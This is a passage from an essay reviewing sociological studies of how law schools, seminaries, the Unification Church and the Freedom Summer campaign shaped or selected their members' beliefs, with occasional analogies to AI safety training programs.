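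The interviews show how students made sense of the change. Early on, one criticized corporate practice and hoped to work on health care for the elderly. Late in her third year, she told Granfield that she was going to Wall Street and that there was nothing she would rather do. Another student found it rewarding to help poor clients through a legal clinic but still joined a large firm. In Granfield's interpretation, law school had confirmed to her that she was right to care about these problems and that she did not have to act on that concern after graduating. She seems to have kept her values and changed only her view of what they required, a change that a survey of values could easily miss.

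Granfield also studied the school's informal curriculum. In *Learning Collective Eminence* (1992), he and Thomas Koenig describe how ambitious newcomers learn to cooperate with their classmates instead of competing with them. From orientation week onward, students hear that everyone at Harvard can succeed professionally and that only neurotic "gunners" try to outdo their peers. This message might make the usual corporate job feel like a shared achievement, so a student who turned one down could seem to be rejecting the group.

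### Jobs and debt as rival explanations

Students may take corporate jobs for reasons that have little to do with classroom language. Erlanger and colleagues traced the Wisconsin class to their first jobs and had usable answers from 128 graduates. Before law school, 68 of them had expressed at least some interest in reform work. Only 17 of the 128 started in legal aid, a public defender's office or a nonprofit, and 14 of those 17 had expressed that interest.

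If those had been the only 17 such jobs open to the class, at least 51 of the 68 interested students, or 75 percent, would have had to work elsewhere even if they had kept their ideals. The number of idealists who take ordinary jobs is therefore weak evidence of how many of them law school converted.

Activism before law school predicted who would take these jobs better than expressed interest did. Among the interested students, 35 percent of those who had joined a demonstration in college took such a job, compared with none of those who had not. This looks like selection, though the numbers are small. Students who joined a social action program during law school were also more likely to take such a job (39 percent, compared with 16 percent of those who did not join). But the difference was not statistically significant, and the most committed students may have been the ones who joined.

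Bliss's interviews help show when the change happens. Between 2008 and 2014, Bliss conducted 153 interviews with 66 students at an elite law school. Eighteen of them arrived preferring public interest work but accepted internships at large firms in their second year. At the end of their first year, these students still tended to disapprove of corporate law. They applied to the firms tentatively, partly because firms hired earlier than public interest employers and applying seemed the safe option.

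Students' accounts of themselves changed more during job interviews with firms. They told recruiters a new story about why they had come to law school and what they wanted from it, and many began to believe it. This way of talking may well have changed their outlook, but they learned it from employers rather than professors. The change was often incomplete, as many remained ashamed of choosing firms, and three students went into public interest work after all when firms deferred or withdrew their offers.

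Bliss did not study the classroom directly, so the first year may still have prepared students for what happened in these interviews. Bliss found that most new students had a genuine but vague preference for public interest work, whereas some skeptics doubt that there was much idealism to lose and suspect that new students only say what sounds good. Students claimed more certainty among like-minded classmates than they admitted in a research interview, so some of the later "drift" may have been doubt they already had.

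In Granfield's survey, 58 percent of students said that loans had influenced their decision to work for a private firm, but Bliss notes that quantitative studies have repeatedly failed to find a strong link between debt and choice of job. Among Wisconsin students interested in public interest jobs, the ten who expected the most debt were the least likely to take one, while the eleven who expected slightly less debt were the most likely.

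A lottery at New York University's law school gives better evidence. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, compared two aid packages of equal monetary value that the school had randomly assigned to admitted students. One was a loan that the school would pay off if the student worked in public interest law. The other covered tuition from the start, but students had to pay it back if they did not do such work. In an earlier version of the paper, Field reported that in classes where the lottery had not affected who enrolled, students who won the tuition package were 36 to 45 percent more likely to take a first job in public interest law.

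The packages were assigned at random, so selection is not a plausible explanation. Field's result suggests that people dislike being in debt enough for it to affect their careers, even when the packages are worth the same amount. But the result is a relative increase, and it doesn't show that debt causes most of the drift. Jobs and money probably explain more of where law graduates work than classroom language does, but they are less able to explain why students came to think that Nader's work required less legal skill.

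### Three effects of a technical language

A technical language can make thought more precise. The student who learned to say that the case "was appealed" could distinguish a legal step from a disagreement. If people agree because they have all learned to make a real distinction, their agreement is not suspicious.

Technical words can also mark who belongs. Bliss compares law students planning public interest careers with the jazz musicians Becker studied, who used special terms to set themselves apart from "squares". The students called their corporate classmates "gunners" and "sellouts". People can use such words fluently to gain acceptance, so their fluency is poor evidence of what they believe.

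Finally, a technical language can make some objections hard to state. A law student who thinks a decision was cruel may have no way to say so in an argument about how to measure damages. According to Bliss, Granfield found that Harvard students who ignored the norms of objectivity and neutrality often struck their classmates as irrelevant or crazy. An observer might then hear little dissent from people who privately disagree.

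The word "holding" can have all three effects. It separates what binds later courts from what does not, identifies the speaker as legally trained, and sets aside much of what the judge said about the people involved. In any field with its own vocabulary, including AI safety, evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. To test for precision, researchers could check whether trained people draw useful distinctions that beginners miss. To test whether the language hides objections, they could privately ask trainees to say in ordinary words what they think their field gets wrong, then compare the answers with what they say in class.

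## Seminaries: training people who already believe

Seminaries, which train clergy, mostly take students who already hold the faith they will preach, whereas people can start law school without firm views about the law. A seminary can therefore build on existing belief instead of having to create it, as a religious movement that recruits strangers must. This raises the question of what several years of training add to a conviction students already had. AI safety programs may resemble seminaries, since few people would spend months working on a danger they thought was imaginary.

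Some students arrive at seminary with their religious formation incomplete. According to an article in The Christian Century, more of a minister's formation now takes place at seminary, and schools have to do "remedial work on what it means to be a believer". But even these students chose to train for the ministry.

### How two schools taught their outlooks

*Being There* (Carroll, Wheeler and colleagues, 1997) describes two unnamed Protestant seminaries that researchers observed over three academic years, from 1989 to 1992. One was evangelical, in the Reformed (Calvinist) tradition, and the other belonged to mainline Protestantism, the older and generally more liberal denominations. Mainline scholars studied the evangelical school and evangelical scholars studied the mainline one, according to *Formative Years*, Charry's (1997) review of the book. The researchers lived on campus for periods,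 attended classes, chapel and trustee meetings, and interviewed students and staff to find out what students learned from each school's culture, meaning its shared worldview, rituals, language and everyday habits.

The evangelical students arrived knowing the songs, vocabulary and controversies of evangelical youth culture. In Charry's account, their professors shared their faith but wanted to give it a more rigorous theological basis. Students argued about whether women should be ordained and whether churches should use technology to win converts. These debates stayed within limits set by the Reformed tradition, so a student could disagree with a professor about ordination and still learn from that professor how a Reformed Christian should argue about it.

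The mainline students were older and tended to see the church as a provider of social services. Their professors thought this liberal outlook inadequate. *Church and Academy*, another review, published in First Things, says they taught that mainline congregations were themselves guilty of oppression on grounds of race, gender, class and sexual orientation. The school also told new students about its strict policy on inclusive language. A retiring veteran professor asked for a hymn he had written to be sung at his farewell service, but its words included "Lord", "Father" and "Almighty God", which broke the policy. After a struggle the hymn stayed in, and students who objected pinned a protest message to their clothes, defending the school's policy against one of its own professors.

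Much of this teaching was open, so "hidden curriculum" covers only part of it. But what students picked up outside class may have mattered more. The dissertation *Gendered Gospel, Ungendered Mission* uses interviews and fieldwork at two other evangelical seminaries to examine how students form their ideas about gender. It concludes that stories, physical objects and the use of the body influenced them powerfully. It also concludes that the schools succeeded best when they appealed to more than reason, so a reading list may be a poor guide to what a school teaches.

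### Resistance, and what had changed by graduation

New students at both schools already leaned toward their school's ideology, but the review in First Things reports that they regularly reacted at first with confusion, complaint and resistance. A student who had spent years on church charity, for example, might well resent hearing that it left injustice in place. By the end of their programs, students had largely aligned themselves with their school's teaching.

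The reviewer thought that disagreement within the faculty had helped. Each faculty had a stricter minority. At the evangelical school these were the "Truly Reformed", who insisted on a more rigorous Calvinism, and at the mainline school they were feminist and liberationist professors who condemned the denominations more harshly than their colleagues did. Most students settled on the milder side. A student could reject the strictest teachers, feel independent, and still graduate close to the school's main position. But some of these students may have arrived as moderates and stayed that way.

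Other students changed in ways the faculty did not intend. Charry describes a woman with a "peace and justice" orientation who found the mainline school's divisions so debilitating that she took refuge in the congregations she served and became more centrist. Some white men left grateful to the school for showing them their own racism and sexism. Others felt "absolutely marginalized", and Charry suspects the experience reinforced their traditional views. If the same teaching pushes students in opposite directions, a survey that reports only the average change could show little effect even if many students had changed. The spread of answers, which the Wisconsin researchers also measured in law students, would be more revealing.

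Carroll and colleagues concluded that each school's culture set a goal for how students should understand themselves and gave them a "tool kit" of knowledge, practices and skills for the problems of ministry. Students can acquire the tools without fully accepting the goal. McLuhan (2014), in *Character as a Sociological Phenomenon*, drew on 14 months of fieldwork at two Protestant seminaries and found that students learned to conceal some dispositions as well as regulate them, because they had to show they were fit for ministry. Some of the agreement at graduation may therefore have been situational adjustment. Carroll and colleagues did not follow graduates into their congregations to test this.

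The portraits of the two schools are also open to dispute. The theologian Gabriel Fackre, who had taught a course at the evangelical school during the research, reviewed the book in "Snorkeling at the Seminaries" (*Christianity Today*, 1998). He objected that one professor the researchers treated as typical had visited for a single term, and that they had missed an emotional piety common to faculty and students. He also doubted that the mainline school was typical, because theologians at many other seminaries were trying to recover classical doctrine. Charry plainly disliked what she read about the mainline school. The reviewers agree that both faculties pressed a definite message on students, but it is less certain how far students accepted it.

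### A seminary that played down the minister's authority

*Equals before God* (Kleinman, 1984) describes a seminary with a humanistic ideal of ministry, which taught students to treat laypeople as equals and to play down the authority of the role they were training for. This complicates the assumption that a professional school strengthens its students' professional identity. Huntington's question to medical students, about whether they had felt like doctors or students, makes sense on that assumption.

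Medical students can justify their years of study by pointing to what they can do for patients that other people can't. Ministers who believe they stand no higher than their congregation, and should not claim to, will find it harder to say what sets them apart. A student who fully accepted this ideal might tell a researcher that they did not feel like a minister at all. The researcher would record a weak professional identity and might conclude that the school had little influence, when it had taught its ideal very well.

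One such school is enough to refute the claim that professional training always strengthens professional identity, though it doesn't show how often the claim fails. But the students may have acquired a professional identity that they expressed by denying their special status. Refusing deference gracefully may itself be a professional skill, and Kleinman calls the students "humanistic professionals" in the book's subtitle.

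Whatever identity seminaries provide may not be enough for the job. Religion Online's *Seminary Education Tested by Praxis* reports from interviews that recent graduates were mostly trying to see themselves as professionals who could provide the services a congregation wanted. The interviewers had expected the main task of the first years in ministry to be testing one's vision against parish life.

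### Social ties and prayer

Even ministers who believe in equality may become somewhat distant from their congregations. Finke and Dougherty (2002), in *The Effects of Professional Training*, argue that seminaries give clergy two kinds of capital that laypeople lack. Social capital is the resources people gain through their relationships. Religious capital is a person's mastery of, and emotional attachment to, a particular religious culture.

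Finke and Dougherty's argument about social capital rests on examples. Mormon bishops serve for three to six years and then return to being ordinary members, so their lasting ties are local. A seminary-trained Protestant pastor might serve for just as long but then moves to another congregation, and looks to other clergy for friendship, information and jobs. Finke and Dougherty infer that trained clergy will follow the norms of the profession more and those of the congregation less. Training can therefore have lasting effects without deeply changing the trainees, because graduates stay in contact with people who trained with them.

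*Making a difference* (Runion, 1998) gives the idea some support. It compared graduates of a seminary and a Bible college, both in the Church of the Nazarene. The type of school had little influence on graduates' skills but a strong influence on their career mobility. Runion thought the effect on mobility was partly because the two schools certified people for different levels of the profession, and a certificate can help people advance regardless of what they have learned.

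Finke and Dougherty used survey data to study religious capital. The first survey covered clergy from 45 denominations in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, in 1994. Clergy reported how many hours a week they spent in prayer and meditation, whether they had received structured religious training, and how much that training had emphasized spiritual formation, meaning cultivating a student's own religious life. "Sectarian" here covers Protestant groups such as Pentecostals and Seventh-day Adventists.

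| Denominational group | Weekly hours of prayer, untrained clergy | Weekly hours of prayer, trained clergy | Emphasis on spiritual formation in training (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional mainline | 5.50 | 3.27 | 4.13 |
| Conservative mainline | too few to report | 3.44 | 4.86 |
| Sectarian | 7.56 | 4.62 | 5.54 |
| Catholic | too few to report | 6.66 | 5.68 |
| All | 6.60 | 4.40 | – |

Finke and Dougherty found that trained clergy prayed about 2.6 hours a week less than untrained clergy, after adjusting for denomination, age, salary, years in ministry and several other characteristics. They write that training "reduces" time spent in prayer. Among trained clergy, each extra point of emphasis on spiritual formation was associated with nearly half an hour more prayer a week.

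The survey does not establish that, because it did not measure how much anyone prayed before training. Finke and Dougherty expected the gap largely because of selection. Congregations that choose a minister from among their members can pick someone whose devotion they have seen for years, whereas a profession with formal entry requirements selects more on credentials. Untrained clergy would then pray more even if seminary didn't change anyone's habits. The response rate was also only 36 percent, and most of the smallest sectarian churches did not reply.

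Prior differences could explain the result for spiritual formation too. Finke and Dougherty acknowledge in a note that students are "not empty vessels" when they enter, and that future pastors gravitate toward seminaries that match their existing beliefs. A devout applicant might well choose a school that promises plenty of prayer. Another possible explanation, that prayerful clergy remember everything about their training fondly, is less likely because emphasis on theology, social activism or practical skills had no strong relationship with prayer.

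The second survey covered 2,657 students graduating from about 50 American seminaries in 1996. The students reported whether their trust in God, ability to pray and faith had grown since they enrolled, which is closer to a measure of change. Those who were more satisfied with their spiritual formation reported more growth on all three, and satisfaction predicted growth better than denomination or degree type did. But their answers rely on memory of their earlier selves, and people whose faith had grown would naturally be pleased with the part of the program meant to make it grow. A no-show comparison that began before the first term would be a much better test.

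### Changing a belief without creating it

The evangelical seminary that Carroll and colleagues studied tried to make students' existing belief more specific, by turning a general Christian conviction into a worked-out Reformed theology. A survey that asked seminarians only whether they believed in God would miss most of what the researchers described, since nearly all would probably say yes both on their first day and at graduation. Becker and Geer thought that medical students' idealism became more specific in a similar way.

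Students at the mainline school already cared about social problems, and the faculty wanted them to see their own churches as part of the cause. Older surveys that Finke and Dougherty review suggest that such differences between schools persist in their graduates. In a 1981 study, Blanchard surveyed United Methodist clergy. Those from seminaries that combined Christian tradition with spiritual formation preferred pastoral work in a local church, while those from seminaries that combined tradition with awareness of the secular world gave more attention to social activism. Studying a single denomination removes some prior differences, but Methodists could still choose a seminary that suited them. Selection may therefore explain why almost all graduates were Christians and, in part, what kind of Christians they became.

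Training can also unsettle belief. Crises of faith are common enough among seminarians that Kidd (2018), in *Beyond "It Gets Better"*, devoted a thesis project to how student affairs staff could support students through them. Graduates who keep their faith may hold it in a form their congregations do not recognize. According to a historian whom Finke and Dougherty cite, professors at Southern Baptist seminaries often warned students not to tell parishioners "everything you learned in seminary".

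Between late 1982 and early 1984, Southern Baptist congregations dismissed about 1,600 pastors. Seminary graduates made up 71 percent of those dismissed but only 45 percent of all the denomination's pastors, so congregations dismissed graduates at about three times the rate of other pastors. Finke and Dougherty leave open whether this was because of the graduates' training, their theology or the way congregations had selected them.

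## The Unification Church: how conversion worked and how rarely it happened

Unlike a seminary, a religious movement that recruits strangers must persuade people who mostly start without its faith. A change of belief should therefore be easier to see in such a movement, which makes these movements worth studying whether or not one accepts the charge that AI safety resembles a religion.

In the early 1960s, the sociologists Lofland and Stark studied a tiny group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Their article, *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), disguised the names, but later researchers identify the group as the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. A missionary called Miss Lee in the article arrived in 1959 and took two years to win five fully committed converts.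 Lofland and Stark observed the group for more than a year and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and some people who had shown interest without joining. By mid-1963 there were 21 converts in all, and the researchers had complete information on 15.

Lofland and Stark distinguished verbal converts, who sincerely professed the doctrine but did nothing for the group, from total converts. Total converts typically lived together, gave their wages to a common fund and spent their spare time recruiting.

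### Seven conditions for conversion

Lofland and Stark thought a person had to meet seven conditions to become a total convert. The first was a lasting and acutely felt tension between the life they wanted and the life they had. A convert called Elmer, for example, saw himself as a scholar and inventor, but he had dropped out of college twice and worked in a plywood factory. Lofland and Stark thought many people who never joined such a group had worse problems than his.

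Converts also had to understand their problems in religious terms. Other people might blame their own minds and see a psychiatrist, or blame society and turn to politics. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, and never settled on either explanation.

The third condition was seeking. Ordinary churches had disappointed the converts, who had begun to look elsewhere for religious answers. One attended a Religious Science church in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening. Seekers did not need to agree with much of the group's doctrine beforehand. They all believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose, but most expected a new age to arrive gradually and came to think that the end was near only when they converted.

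Converts then met the group at a turning point, when an old commitment had ended or was about to. Some had just moved or left school, and one graduate student had failed his qualifying examinations.

The fifth condition was an emotional bond with at least one member, which often formed while the recruit still found the doctrine strange. Miss Lee recalled that when she first enjoyed the company of the founder and his followers in Korea, she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Her first American converts were mostly friends already: three housewives who were neighbors, one of their husbands, and his workmate. Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

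Sixth, converts had no strong ties to outsiders who might hold them back, and most had nobody close enough to notice that they were converting. One newly married student was well on the way to converting, but his wife seemed embarrassed by the group. One night, before a prayer meeting, he said in tears that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

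These six conditions could produce a verbal convert. To become a total convert, a person also needed intensive interaction with members, daily or even hourly. Miss Lee's first American converts professed belief for many months, but they gave the group their time and money only after she moved into one couple's home. Another woman, who had her own apartment, resisted moving in with the group for about 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

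### Why the conditions accumulate

Lofland and Stark compare the conditions to a funnel. Each one reduces the number of people who might convert, and works only in combination with the others. If half of all people met the first condition, half of those met the second, and so on, only one person in 128 would meet all seven. Conversion could therefore be rare even if no single condition was. The conditions also did not have to arise in a fixed order. Someone might have been friends with a member for years, for example, but the friendship might have mattered only after they lost a job.

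The first three conditions describe people before they met the group, so they are a form of selection. The group then influenced people through bonds and intensive interaction, and a turning point and weak outside ties made them more available to be influenced. Lofland and Stark thought the group had few advantages, if any, over other unusual religions in appealing to such people, and was simply present and able to befriend them. On this account, selection explains who might join some group of this kind, but which one they join depends on personal contact.

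Lofland and Stark make the strong claim that all seven conditions seem necessary and together appear sufficient. A single convert who lacked one of the conditions would show that it was not necessary. To test whether the seven are sufficient, researchers would have to look for people who met them all and still did not convert. Lofland and Stark describe a few people who turned back and explain each case by a missing condition, but they do not systematically compare converts with anyone else. They also warn that a model based on one small group might not apply widely.

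### Testing the model on other groups

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement that also hoped to change the world by converting people. Its members chanted and recruited others, but did not live communally. Snow and Phillips drew on Snow's year and a half of participation in the movement, interviews with 15 core members, and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 gave enough detail for most of the comparisons.

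Converts recalled an average of about three problems each from their earlier lives, but this is weak evidence for the condition of tension because many Americans would have reported similar problems. In a 1957 survey, about 41 percent of adults reported marital problems and 75 percent reported problems raising their children. Some converts also said that they had noticed their problems only after joining, including one who had thought he was "pretty cool" until he came to believe, through chanting, that he had been a total loser.

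Only 22 percent of the converts clearly had a religious way of solving problems before they joined, and Snow and Phillips used this figure to estimate how many had been seekers. The others had turned to things like drugs, therapy or politics, or had drifted. The figure may understate how many were already sympathetic to Buddhism, because a drifter with no stated religion could still have been open to it.

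As many as 72 percent of converts mentioned an event, such as a divorce or losing a job, that might count as a turning point. But when converts themselves spoke of a turning point, they usually meant something that happened after they joined. For one woman, it was seeing the movement's leader wave in her direction at a convention.

The evidence most clearly contradicted the condition of weak outside ties. Friends or relatives had recruited 82 percent of the converts, so the movement depended on its members' relationships with outsiders. It taught people to look for the cause of their troubles in themselves, and some converts said this had helped them get along with roommates or parents.

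Snow and Phillips concluded that only bonds with members and intensive interaction were essential to conversion. People recruited by strangers on the street seemed to convert only if they then made friends in the movement. Each newcomer had a Junior Group Leader, typically their recruiter, who answered questions, visited them at home and took them along to recruit others. Members heard repeatedly that a newcomer who lost this contact would probably drop out.

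The evidence for these two conditions is also incomplete. People tend to resemble their friends, and nobody counted the friends who heard about chanting and declined. The testimonies also came from active members and were published in a newspaper that the movement used partly to attract recruits.

In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies, including both studies above. The table sets their results beside those for Nichiren Shoshu. The last column counts only groups with clear evidence of a condition and leaves out mixed cases.

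| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu converts | Groups with clear evidence, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Average of 3.1 problems recalled, some noticed only after joining | 7 |
| Religious way of solving problems | 22% | 6 |
| Seeking | 22% | 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned a possible one | 5 |
| Bonds with members | 82% recruited by friends or relatives | 8 |
| Weak outside ties | Often the reverse | 6 |
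| Intensive interaction | Central to the movement's methods | 9 |

The counts alone do not show that bonds are indispensable and tension is not, since they differ by only one group, eight against seven. Greil and Rudy relied more on the quality of the evidence. They distrusted reports of tension and turning points because these came from converts looking back. Seeking and weak outside ties seemed to matter mainly in groups, such as Hare Krishna, that the public stigmatized and that expected members to give up their old roles. People are unlikely to come across such a group by chance, and their families are likely to object when they do.

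Bonds were missing in two cases, a UFO group and a study of Mormon converts. Greil and Rudy doubt that the new Mormons had converted at all, because the study gave no evidence that their outlook had changed. They say the UFO group's structure and ideology discouraged close ties. Snow and Phillips had earlier set the UFO group aside on the grounds that its recruits had not really converted, since they already saw themselves as metaphysical seekers and treated joining as the next step. Distinguishing joining from converting is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone who joined without making friends can be said not to have really converted. A safer conclusion is that people who need to change their minds to join a group usually have friends in it, though people who already agree with it can join without any.

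The ten studies also tended to assume that everyone who joined had converted. Greil and Rudy cite research suggesting that people may commit to Hare Krishna well before they understand or accept its ideas, and that active members of the UFO group had persistent doubts. Much of what looked like belief could therefore have been situational adjustment. Where people did change, Greil and Rudy saw nothing specifically religious about the process and thought sociologists could explain it with the same concepts they use for any other kind of socialization.

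### How converts retell their past

Most of what researchers knew about converts' earlier lives came from the converts themselves. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) argue that conversion changes how people interpret everything, including their own past. They call this biographical reconstruction. A 16-year-old Nichiren Shoshu member remembered that before joining she cared only about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high with friends, and concluded, "I was really a bum." She might have described those months differently at the time. Snow and Machalek do not think converts mean to deceive anyone. Everyone revises their past to some extent, but converts do so more because their new belief changes how they see all of it.

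If conversion makes people remember themselves as unhappy, converts will tell interviewers that they used to be unhappy even if they were no unhappier than their neighbors. Researchers who rely on these interviews to find out why people convert could then mistake an effect of conversion for a cause.

McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, adds that a story needs a certain structure whatever actually happened. It begins with a problem, the main character looks for a solution, and a moment of recognition leads to the ending. Lofland and Stark's tension, seeking and turning point fit this pattern closely. The same person applying for a job or seeking a divorce would choose other events from their life and link them differently. Groups also teach their members how to tell the story. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, tend to describe a slow recognition of the truth instead of a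 sudden change, and make their organization the main character.

The early converts' troubles could still have been real, and Elmer had in fact left college twice. But McKinnon shows that the stories would probably have included a problem in any case, so they are weak evidence that problems led to conversion. Testing whether they did requires a comparison group or measurements taken at the time, and Greil and Rudy report one study of each kind. Heirich found that Catholic Pentecostals recalled a lot of stress, but that a matched sample of other people recalled about as much. Galanter questioned people at a Unification Church workshop in the United States and found that their wellbeing was lower than that of a matched group of non-members. Unhappiness may therefore make some people more willing to attend, though probably less often than converts' stories suggest.

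Greil and Rudy trust converts' accounts of events more than their accounts of feelings, since other people can often confirm when someone moved to a city or who introduced them to the group. Lofland and Stark also saw some of the friendships form. This is a good reason to trust the evidence about bonds more than the evidence about tension, but the tests may have supported the role of bonds partly because bonds are easier to observe.

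Snow and Machalek thought their argument applied to politics and careers as well as religion. A researcher who says that a fellowship changed their mind about AI may be right, but may also have forgotten how much they already agreed. Someone who did adopt a new view may also come to feel that they always held it. An application written before the fellowship would be better evidence than either recollection.

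### Following people from before they joined

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, avoided part of this problem by following people who had not yet decided whether to join. The Unification Church in Britain invited her to study it, but agreeing on terms took about two years, as she recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011). She insisted on independent funding and a full membership list, so that she could select interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the movement's centers for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups.

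Barker tracked more than a thousand people who signed up for live-in workshops in or near London during 1979. About 10 percent joined the Church, and most of them left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5 percent of the original group were still members by then. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) gives the final figure as 4 percent, counting full-time members, and describes the workshop as lasting two days. According to Barker, an American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

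These people had shown some interest by agreeing to attend, so the share of the general public who would have joined must have been much smaller. The movement had fewer than 150 members in the country, although many people believed it had tens or even hundreds of thousands. When Barker gave the true figure on the radio, indignant listeners contacted the station. One of them, the chair of an anti-cult group, said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. He and Barker could both have been right, since hundreds of people can pass through a movement that never has more than 150 members at once.

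High turnover also affects what an outsider sees. Someone who visited a center in 1981 would have met committed believers but not the more than 90 percent of workshop guests who had never joined or had already left, and might have concluded that the workshops were extremely persuasive. The people who remain in a group can therefore agree strongly even if its recruitment process fails to persuade nearly everyone.

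Comparing guests who joined with guests who did not can also show who was more open to the movement. Greil and Rudy report that in Galanter's American study, joiners had a stronger need for affiliation and non-joiners had more ties outside the group. The difference in outside ties supports Lofland and Stark's sixth condition, at least for a communal and stigmatized group, without relying on converts' later accounts. Barker also found differences in thinking and emotion between joiners and non-joiners who attended. But neither comparison measures the workshop's effect, because everyone compared had attended. A no-show comparison would need people who accepted the invitation but missed the workshop.

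### The dispute over brainwashing

From the mid-1970s, anti-cult groups told parents that the Unification Church had used almost irresistible techniques on their adult children. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" large sums to kidnap their children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker thought her results showed that the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, because most guests did not join and most who joined later left on their own. She thought kidnapping members was unnecessary as well as illegal, and could make things worse, because many went back to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

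In an earlier review, *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) reported that sociologists tended to reject the idea of brainwashing, while its academic supporters tended to be psychologists or psychiatrists, with exceptions on both sides. She objected that supporters had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Former members who had left on their own were considerably less critical. One likely reason is that deprogramming teaches people a new way to tell their story. But parents may have been more likely to hire a deprogrammer when a child's experience was particularly bad, in which case deprogrammed members would have had more to complain about.

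Critics of Barker's argument reply that 4 percent is a lot. They point out that only about 1 percent of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people went home to their families and jobs instead of becoming full-time missionaries. They add that a technique can be powerful without working on everybody, just as a painkiller can be effective even if it doesn't cure everyone's headache.

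The comparison with Graham is weaker than it looks because people who agree to spend two days at a workshop have probably shown more interest than most of the audience at a rally. Those who were still members after two years had also had far more than a weekend's contact with the movement, so the 4 percent reflects those two years as well as the workshop. A better comparison would be with people who try out another demanding way of life, such as that of a monastery.

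The critics are right, though, that a low success rate does not rule out a strong effect on a few people. Barker's figures refute the claim many parents had heard, that almost nobody could resist, but they do not show how freely the 4 percent who stayed had chosen. Some critics define mind control by the conditions a group imposes rather than by the results. Evidence that most people leave then can't refute the theory, but these critics also can't cite the people who stay as evidence for it.

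Part of the disagreement is about what "brainwashing" means. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, point out that it can refer to a person's mental state or to a program that an organization runs. A group could run such a program and fail with most of the people in it. Kent and Lindquist also cite the sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent years in a political cult and thinks that brainwashing takes a long time and does not typically happen during recruitment. If she is right, the number of people who joined after a workshop is weak evidence about whether brainwashing occurred. The number who left later is better evidence, although many may have left before the process had gone very far.

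The two sides seem to have moved somewhat closer since then. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the concept, said that brainwashed people are unfree only in the sense that social constraints make everyone unfree. Barker later interviewed a convicted terrorist who had been groomed as a suicide bomber, and concluded that social influences had controlled her mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". If both are right, researchers should ask how strongly a setting constrains people and how easily they can leave it. A two-day workshop that nine in ten guests left without joining the Church probably constrained them much less than that woman's training constrained her.

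Some scholars in this argument had money or loyalties at stake. Kent and Lindquist describe some who testified in court for one side or the other, and some whose work the movements supported. Barker first met the Unification Church when it invited her to speak at a conference, and she defended academics who attended such events. This is a reason to read her interpretations with some care, but sympathy for the movement is less likely to have distorted her counts of who joined and left, especially since the American study found similar results.

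Robbins also objects, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, that accusations of mind control shift attention from a group's nature and goals to its methods of recruitment. How people came to believe something is a separate question from whether it is true. Lofland and Stark's converts believed the world would return to the Garden of Eden by 1967, and anyone could check that prediction when the year came, whether the converts had come to believe it through friendship, loneliness or careful study.

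## Freedom Summer and anti-abortion activism: whether belief comes before joining

Lofland and Stark's converts mostly made friends in the group before they accepted its doctrine. Findings from two well-known studies of American activists seem to conflict on whether the same is true in politics. The students who volunteered for a civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964 already believed in the cause when they applied. Many of the anti-abortion activists in a later study went to their first event before they had made up their minds about abortion. In both movements, though, people tended to get involved through someone they knew.

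### Who went to Mississippi

In the Freedom Summer project, civil rights organizations recruited volunteers to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. About a thousand people volunteered, most of them white students from northern universities, according to a review in the French magazine Contretemps. The work was dangerous. Near the start of the project, Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

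In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used Freedom Summer application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but withdrew. The comparison is strong because both groups had volunteered for the same project and filled in the forms before they could know how the summer would turn out.

The volunteers who went belonged to more organizations than the no-shows, had been more active in civil rights, and had more and closer ties to others who went. Strength of conviction made little difference. McAdam writes in his 1988 book *Freedom Summer* that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed to Freedom Summer than the no-shows", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Activism and social linkages*.

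Conviction may still have mattered. Few people would apply to spend a summer in Mississippi without a good deal of it, so the study compares committed people with each other. Entrance scores might similarly be poor predictors of which medical students will graduate, although most people who failed the entrance exam would struggle. Applicants also had reason to sound committed because they wanted to be accepted, which could have hidden real differences between them. In McAdam's own model, strong agreement with a movement's values disposes people to take part, and earlier activism and supportive networks then lead them to act on those values.

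People may join partly because they don't want to let a friend down. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) argue in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* that we often agree to requests from people we know because we value the relationship and want to conform. A student who had applied alone could withdraw more easily than one who would have to explain the decision to a roommate who was going to Mississippi.

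But the link between ties and participation may not be causal. Two friends may have applied together and then decided together. If both went, each would count as having a tie to a participant, and if both withdrew, neither would, even if they withdrew because both had been offered a summer job. Committed people may also be more likely to have activist friends. The records of earlier activism help with this second problem, but a form can capture only some of what makes one applicant more determined than another.

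### What the summer changed

About twenty years later, McAdam surveyed 212 people who had gone and 118 who had not. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, Solidarities' summary of his book, reports that the participants had been much more involved in left-wing activism since 1964 than the others. When McAdam adjusted for other influences using regression analysis, taking part in Freedom Summer was the strongest predictor of later activism. Kirkus Reviews quotes his conclusion that the events of the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers".

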